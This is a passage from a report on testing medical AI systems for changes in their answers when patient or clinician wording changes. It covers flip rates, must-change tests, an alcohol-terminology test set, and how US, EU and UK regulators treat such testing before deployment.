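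Some of the answers to the original wording will be wrong. Even if rewording a question corrects the answer, a patient who used the original words would still get bad advice. The clinic should therefore count the dangerous errors for each wording as well as how often the answer changes between wordings.

An overall rate can also hide a problem in one group of patients. If 800 messages from native English speakers have a flip rate of 2% and 200 messages from other patients have a rate of 7%, the overall rate is 3%. The smaller group's rate is less certain (95% confidence interval about 4% to 11%), but even the lower end is twice the rate for native speakers. The report should give each group's flip rate, the direction of its flips and the number of patients tested.

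Some groups are so small that a random sample will miss them. The training notes in the 2021 study included only seven that mentioned a transgender patient, too few to show how the term affected predictions. Inserting it into thousands of other notes showed that all three classifiers predicted a lower risk of death when a note described the patient as transgender. Van Aken and colleagues suggest this is probably because most such patients in the training notes were young. The average drop was small, but an older transgender patient could receive a misleadingly low score.

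### Must-change tests in practice

In a must-change test, a clinician takes a message from the same sample, alters one decisive fact, and writes down the new correct answer before the system receives either version. For example, a patient writes that her headache "built up over the afternoon", and the clinic's doctors agree that it can wait for a routine appointment. In the altered version, the headache "was at its worst within seconds", and the answer must change to "emergency".

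The clinic should also reword both versions. The system passes if it answers "routine" to every wording of the gradual headache and "emergency" to every wording of the sudden one. A system that recognises only the textbook phrase "worst headache of my life" would fail, although it might pass an ordinary must-change test that used that phrase.

The altered facts should include the kinds that language software tends to mishandle, such as negation, timing, doses, and left and right. GPT-5.2, for example, recorded ataxia from a note that said "No ataxia". The clinic should count a test as passed only if the new answer is correct, since a system can change its answer without understanding the altered fact.

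Must-change results are most useful when a clinic is deciding whether to adopt a repair. Suppose retraining reduces the flip rate from 9% to 4% but also lowers the pass rate on must-change tests from 92% to 80%. The system may have become more consistent partly by ignoring clinical facts. A clinic that looked only at the flip rate would install the retrained system without noticing that it was worse.

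### A test set for the alcohol terms

The three alcohol terms make a good small test set because the expected answer depends on the rest of the note. In the table, the system estimates a patient's risk of misusing opioids. In half of the notes, the doctor lists every criterion the patient meets for an alcohol disorder. In the other half, the term is the only information about the patient's drinking.

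| Change of term | Expected score, criteria listed | Expected score, term alone | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| "alcohol abuse" to "alcohol dependence" | Same | Same or higher | "Dependence" usually indicates a more severe problem |
| "alcohol abuse" to "alcohol use disorder" | Same | Same or higher | The new term covers every degree of severity, while "abuse" roughly matches the mild form |
| "alcohol dependence" to "alcohol use disorder" | Same | Same or lower | The new term also includes mild cases |
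| "alcohol abuse" to "mild alcohol use disorder" | Same | Same | American hospitals use the same billing code for both |
| "alcohol dependence" to "moderate alcohol use disorder" | Same | Same | American hospitals use the same billing code for both |

When a note lists the criteria a patient meets, it already shows the severity, so changing the term should not change the score. A system that scores a patient at 0.06 with "abuse" and 0.04 with "dependence" fails whether or not the note lists criteria. With a cut-off of 0.05, like the one in Wisconsin, it would also drop the alert for the patient whose problem appears more serious.

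The tester has to replace every mention of the term, including any official code name the hospital's software inserted, or the note will contradict itself. All other words should stay the same, unlike in the 2019 *Science* example.

The expected answers depend on the decision. If the system decides whether nurses should watch for alcohol withdrawal, "dependence" alone can justify a yes where "abuse" does not. If it recommends pain relief, a patient described as having "alcohol abuse" should not get worse treatment than one described as having "mild alcohol use disorder", because the terms differ mainly in the attitude they convey.

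The set also needs tests where the edit should change the score. In notes where "alcohol dependence" stands alone, the tester can replace it with "no history of alcohol problems". The score should fall if the system uses alcohol problems as evidence of risk, and it should never rise.

### The case against strict invariance

A system fails a strict invariance test if any harmless rewording changes its answers. One objection is that, with enough runs, even a trivial difference becomes statistically significant.

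In *Testing for LLM response differences*, Acharyya, Priebe and Helm (2025) asked Llama-3-8B whether the statistician Ronald Fisher was great, 168,700 times with the name "RA Fisher" and 168,700 times with "R.A. Fisher". The model answered yes in about 87.0% of runs without the full stops and 94.8% with them, and a standard test rejected the hypothesis that the two rates were equal. Acharyya and colleagues argue that such a result is statistically significant but makes no practical difference to the user.

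Their example is better evidence for testing than against it. A gap of nearly 8 percentage points is large, and about 210 runs of each version would usually have been enough to detect it. If the answer had been "go to the emergency department", the full stops would have changed the advice for almost 80 patients in every 1,000. However, the caption of their figure words the second question slightly differently, as "Was he a great man?", so the full stops may not explain the whole gap.

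In a large sample, even a very small difference can be statistically significant, so the clinic can set a margin in advance. Suppose it accepts an excess flip rate of up to 3 points. A system with an excess of 0.2 points and a confidence interval of 0.1 to 0.3 would pass, although the difference is statistically significant. The system in the paired example, with an interval of 2.3 to 7.7, would not pass.

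Acharyya and colleagues propose a different solution. The user supplies a set of rewordings that ought to be equivalent, and the test estimates the share of yes answers for each one. If $\hat p_j$ is the share for rewording $j$ and $\hat p'$ the share for the question under test, the test statistic is

$$T=\min_j\left|\hat p_j-\hat p'\right|$$

The test reports a difference only if $T$ exceeds a chosen limit, meaning the new question's share is far from the share for every harmless rewording.

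Using the variation among harmless rewordings as a baseline is a good way to find out whether changing a patient's gender has more effect than an ordinary paraphrase. But it is a poor safety test, because it treats that variation as acceptable. If harmless rewordings produce "emergency" in 60% to 95% of runs, a new wording that produces it in 61% will pass, even though such a wide range is itself dangerous.

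Another objection is that doctors are inconsistent too, so it may seem unfair to demand more consistency from a machine. The medical students who read the MedPerturb texts had an agreement score of 0.2 to 0.4, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The readers of a text all gave the same answer about 14% less often than the models did.

But those figures compare different readers of the same text, whereas an invariance test measures whether the same reader would change her advice if the patient used other words. Disagreement among clinicians does show that some messages have more than one acceptable answer. The clinic can allow for this by accepting any answer its doctors consider reasonable and keeping its strictest limits for messages on which they agree.

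Few rewordings are perfectly equivalent, so a strict test will count some reasonable answers as failures. Clinician checks reduce this problem but don't eliminate it. Fraile Navarro and colleagues, for example, replaced eight faulty rewrites out of 60. The clinic should therefore have a doctor reread every pair that produces a dangerous flip before attributing the flip to the system. The doctor should also reread some pairs that did not flip, because removing faulty rewrites only when they cause a flip would make the measured flip rate too low.

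### Testing again and reporting the results

A passing result applies only to the version the clinic tested. A new model, a different temperature or an extra line in the instructions can change the answers, as Harada's stabilising instructions did. The clinic should keep its test set and run the old and new versions on the same messages for a paired comparison. It should add recent messages as patients' language changes. It should also keep the set private, because a model that has seen the messages in training may do better on them than on new ones.

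Other hospitals can use a published test only if they know exactly what the researchers tested. *The TRIPOD-LLM reporting guideline for studies using large language models* (Gallifant, Afshar and colleagues, 2025) lists 19 main items for researchers to report, including the model's name and version, the instructions, the temperature, the consistency of the outputs, and the results after any update. If a company can change its commercial model without notice, researchers should also report the date they ran it. The guideline does not prescribe how to evaluate a model, so a study could follow it completely without testing any rewordings.

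Many published studies leave out these basic details. *Insufficient reporting quality in large language model studies* (Suh, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 246 radiology studies published between November 2022 and December 2024. Only 27.6% gave the exact version of the model, 41.1% gave the full instructions and 22.8% stated how many times the researchers submitted each question. Of the 51 studies that repeated their questions, 28 analysed whether the answers agreed.

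Reporting did not improve after TRIPOD-LLM first appeared online in July 2024. The share of studies that gave their full instructions fell from 51.6% to 30.3%. The review covers only the next five months, and many researchers had probably finished their work before they could read the guideline, so the figures are weak evidence of its effect. But a hospital that relies on studies from this period often can't tell which model produced the results, or whether the same question would have received the same answer twice.

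## What regulators require before deployment

No general rule in force in the United States, the European Union or the United Kingdom requires developers to reword a patient's case and check whether the answer changes. European law requires more broadly that medical software be repeatable and robust. In the United States, the FDA reviews some medical AI before sale and leaves the rest to developers and hospitals. A company could use a wording test to show that its system is reliable, or rely on other evidence.

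### Which systems the FDA reviews

The FDA can require evidence from a developer before sale only if the software is a medical device. In 2016, Congress excluded software that advises clinicians from the definition of a device if it meets four criteria. Software that fails any of them is a device. *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency applies the criteria.

| To stay outside the definition, the software must... | Example of a system that fails |
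|---|---|
| not analyse medical images or signals from tests and sensors | A vision-language model that reads X-rays |
| work only with medical information, such as symptoms, single test results or guidelines | A program that reads a patient's genetic sequence |
| support a health professional's judgement without replacing or directing it | A chatbot that advises patients |
| let the professional review the basis for its advice | A sepsis alarm, which leaves no time for review |

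The criteria do not depend on how easily the input can be reworded. A symptom that a nurse ticks on a form and the same symptom in a patient's own words both count as medical information, although only the patient's description can vary in wording.

It has become less clear whether an opioid risk score counts as a device. In its 2022 guidance, the FDA listed software that identifies patients with possible opioid addiction as a device, but the 2026 list omits that example. Gonzalez and Newberger (2026) note in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* that the agency also deleted a statement that a risk score for a specific disease always counts as a diagnostic output, which would make the software a device.

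The FDA (2026) now says it will not enforce the device rules for some software that gives a single recommendation, if only one option is clinically appropriate. One example is software that predicts future heart disease from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test. The same program would need review if it predicted a heart attack in the next 24 hours. The examples don't cover opioid risk, so a company selling a program like the Wisconsin screener would have to argue from those about other diseases.

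### What the FDA's documents cover

Four other FDA documents bear on how a manufacturer tests AI, and they differ in status:

- The agency withdrew its 2017 guidance on the clinical evaluation of medical software on 7 January 2026, according to Sheppard Mullin's *“Deregulation” on the Menu* (2026). It had recommended checking that software turns input data into accurate, reliable and precise output. The decision support guidance, reissued three weeks later, still refers to it as existing policy.
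- *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025) recommends what manufacturers should include in an application to sell an AI device. It remains a draft marked "Not for implementation". An FDA agenda puts the final version on its B-list, which is for lower-priority documents.
- Guidance on predetermined change control plans lets manufacturers get advance permission for planned updates. King & Spalding's *FDA Publishes Final Predetermined Change Control Plan Guidance* dates the final version to December 2024, while National Law Review's *FDA Final Guidance PCCP* gives August 2025, probably because the agency reissued it.
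- A discussion paper on generative AI, which includes LLMs, came out on 18 August 2026. It is neither draft nor final guidance, as Lenz (2026) explains in *Regulating a Moving Target*.

Even when guidance is final, a manufacturer can decline to follow its recommendations if it meets the underlying law another way. The decision support guidance recommends warning clinicians about missing, corrupted or unexpected input. "Lumbago" is none of these, so a program could follow the recommendation and still score "lumbago" and "back pain" differently. The guidance also recommends describing patient groups for whom performance is untested or highly variable. A flip rate for patients writing in a second language would fit well in that description, but companies are not required to measure it.

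Repeatability tests, which are common for medical devices, usually don't show how rewording an input changes the output, because they submit the same input again and detect only run-to-run variation.

The FDA's discussion paper leaves more room for a wording test. HLTH's *FDA Explores Regulatory Framework for Generative AI Medical Devices* (2026) describes the underlying problem as systems that can "generate different responses to similar inputs". The agency is considering an assessment modelled loosely on how doctors train and qualify, with benchmark tests followed by confirmation in clinical use. These tests could present each case in several wordings. The FDA is taking comments until 19 October 2026, but Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) notes that the paper proposes no policy changes.

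### Two sets of rules in the European Union

A company that sells medical AI in the EU must follow the Medical Device Regulation, which already applies, and the AI Act, whose duties for medical devices start later. The device regulation requires software to be repeatable and reliable for its intended use. A model at temperature zero could be repeatable and still change its advice when a patient writes "breathless" instead of "short of breath". The reliability requirement is broad enough to cover that change, but the regulation sets no method for measuring it.

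In the EU, most software that informs diagnosis or treatment needs approval from a notified body, an independent organisation that checks products before sale. If an AI device needs this approval, the AI Act treats it as high-risk. The manufacturer must test it before sale against measures and thresholds chosen in advance, and the device must meet the accuracy and robustness requirements in Article 15.

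Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to perform consistently throughout their life. They must be as resilient as possible to "errors, faults or inconsistencies", particularly those that arise from interaction with people or other systems. The manufacturer must also state the system's accuracy in its instructions, but that figure can stay the same even when rewording a question changes individual answers.

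A typing error in a patient's message plausibly counts as an error under Article 15. A correct synonym such as "lumbago" is harder to include because the patient has made no mistake, but a regulator could reasonably read the article as also covering the inconsistency in the system's answers. Article 15 is more explicit about attacks and requires protection against inputs designed to make a model fail. It therefore applies more clearly to the doctor described in *Science* who chooses words to get a prescription approved than to one who uses the same words out of habit.

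Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that the EU postponed these duties in a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus, which is now in force. The date for AI in medical devices moved from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028, according to Taylor Wessing's *Update AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk*. The new date for uses listed separately in the Act's Annex III is earlier, 2 December 2027.

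Annex III of the EU AI Act covers emergency patient triage, so a triage system that is also a medical device may have to meet Annex III's earlier deadline. IPN's *EU "Digital Omnibus on AI"* (2026) notes that Annex III may include some devices. Systems already on sale when the duties begin are generally exempt until their design changes significantly. A note classifier sold in early 2028 could therefore stay outside Article 15 for years if its design doesn't change significantly.

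The delay gives standards bodies more time to write standards that turn general duties into specific tests. One of these standards could bring a wording test into European practice without any change to the Act.

### The United Kingdom and the World Health Organization

The UK has no equivalent of the AI Act. The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) regulates software with a medical purpose under the country's device rules. In *Regulation of AI in healthcare*, the agency says it is still considering what the rules for AI devices should be.

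HTN's *National commission into AI regulation highlights shared accountability, post-market surveillance, innovation* (2026) reports on a call for evidence by an expert commission set up to advise on AI regulation. Of the 761 respondents, 73% disagreed that the current framework is sufficient to ensure safety. Respondents chose to take part, so the figure may not represent clinicians or patients in general.

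The National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare (2026) published its recommendations on 10 September, and the government has yet to respond. One recommendation is that the MHRA authorise products in stages. According to HTN, hospitals with enough experience of AI would use a product early, under extra controls, while more evidence is collected. Those hospitals could collect the wordings their patients use and test the product on them before it is used more widely.

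The World Health Organization's 2024 guidance on large multi-modal models sets general standards that have no legal force unless a government turns them into law. It recommends that developers build models for well-defined tasks with the necessary accuracy and reliability, and that governments have a regulator assess models meant for health care. It also recommends compulsory independent audits of widely used models after release.

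### Three systems under the rules

The table shows who would have to test each system before it reaches patients. In every case, the tester must show that the system works in general but can choose whether to test it on reworded inputs.

| System | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Note classifier sold as a device | The manufacturer, before sale | The manufacturer, before sale, with a notified body checking the evidence |
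| LLM that advises clinicians | Nobody, if it meets the four criteria; otherwise the manufacturer, before sale | The manufacturer, before sale, if it sells the LLM for diagnosis or treatment |
| General chatbot used by patients | The developer, if the chatbot is legally a device, which is disputed | The developer, if it intends the chatbot for a medical purpose |

The requirements are clearest for the classifier. Its manufacturer must give evidence to the FDA or a notified body, and either could ask how synonyms affect the score. After an update, the manufacturer may need permission again unless an approved change plan covers it. That plan could include repeating the wording test to check whether the new version scores "dependence" differently from the old one.

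In the United States, whether the FDA intends to review an LLM that advises clinicians can depend on the patient. The FDA does not intend to enforce its rules for software that recommends either conservative care or a spine specialist for chronic low back pain, but it does intend to review software that makes the same recommendations for acute back pain after an injury, when clinicians may not have time to check the advice. Adding the ability to read a scan would also make the LLM a medical device.

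An LLM that meets the four criteria can reach an American hospital without anyone being required to test it. The law relies on the doctor to review the basis for each recommendation. But that review can't show whether writing "has" instead of "claims to have" would have changed the plan, unless somebody also submits the note with the other wording. European law has no matching exemption for advice that a clinician can review, so the same product would normally need a notified body's approval there.

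The chatbot's regulatory status depends on what its developer intends it for. The FDA considers software that gives patients recommendations about disease to be a medical device, but it chooses not to enforce its rules for some low-risk products. In its marketing, OpenAI says ChatGPT Health is not a tool for diagnosis or symptom screening. The Petrie-Flom Center (2026), a health law centre at Harvard, argues that such a claim is not enough to escape regulation. This argument has force if people predictably use a product to decide whether to go to hospital. But until the FDA or a court adopts it, no regulator checks the chatbot's triage before release.

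This leaves the least oversight over tools for patients, who describe symptoms far less uniformly than doctors and are less able to recognise bad advice. The FDA's discussion paper acknowledges that patients are less able to spot bad advice. Applied Clinical Trials' *FDA Seeks Public Input on Regulatory Framework for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) reports that, according to the discussion paper, functions for patients may warrant stronger controls.

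### Should a wording test be compulsory?

Ordinary evidence can miss the problem completely, which is the best reason to make a test compulsory. If a developer reports high accuracy on only one wording of each case, a hospital buying the system cannot see whether other wordings change the output. Gonzalez and Newberger, who favour some deregulation, worry that risk scores could endanger patients if they are not properly validated. They do not discuss wording, but validation ought to detect a score that changes when a word is replaced with a synonym.

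A central test would also save work. A small clinic may see too few emergencies in a year to estimate how often a change of wording flips the AI's answer, but a manufacturer can pool cases from many hospitals. The cost is modest by the standards of medical regulation. Paying medical students to read the 800 MedPerturb texts would cost about $12,000 at the study's rates, while the FDA's annual registration fee alone is $11,423, according to the libertarian magazine Reason (2025).

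Reason cites that fee to argue against applying device rules to wellness chatbots. It says the rules would burden companies and make the chatbots harder for consumers to get. The objection is strongest for products that actually avoid diagnosis. A wording test would add relatively little to the burden on a company that already has to submit evidence.

MedTech Europe (2026), which represents device manufacturers, wanted the EU to apply its AI requirements through the existing device rules instead of a parallel law. It objected to duplicate paperwork, and a single test within the device rules of how wording affects output would not conflict with that objection.

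Others doubt that any testing before sale can be enough. The UK commission, quoted by HTN, warns that it will become "more difficult and impractical" to assure changes to adaptive AI before sale. The FDA is considering whether to accept more uncertainty before sale in return for more monitoring afterwards, according to Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026). Monitoring is a weak substitute for testing different wordings, because a hospital watching real cases sees only the wording each patient used. It would have to resubmit those cases in other words to find where the output changes.

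A better argument for leaving the details to developers and hospitals is that whether a rewording is harmless depends on the decision and the local vocabulary, as with "abuse" and "dependence". A national list of synonyms would therefore be wrong for some uses. If the test were fixed and public, developers could also train their models to pass it.

A limit on the flip rate alone could make systems more dangerous. In one test, LLaVA-Rad would have met almost any such limit, although nearly all its answers stayed the same when the X-ray was removed. A compulsory test would therefore also have to include must-change cases and, for image models, a trial without the image.

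Regulators could require manufacturers to publish these results without setting a national pass mark, and let each hospital decide what is acceptable for its own use. This would be a small extension in the EU, where manufacturers of high-risk AI will have to state its accuracy once Article 15 applies. Regulators would first have to standardise the measurement, because two studies of LLaVA-Rad produced very different flip rates. Without a common method, a manufacturer could publish the lower figure.
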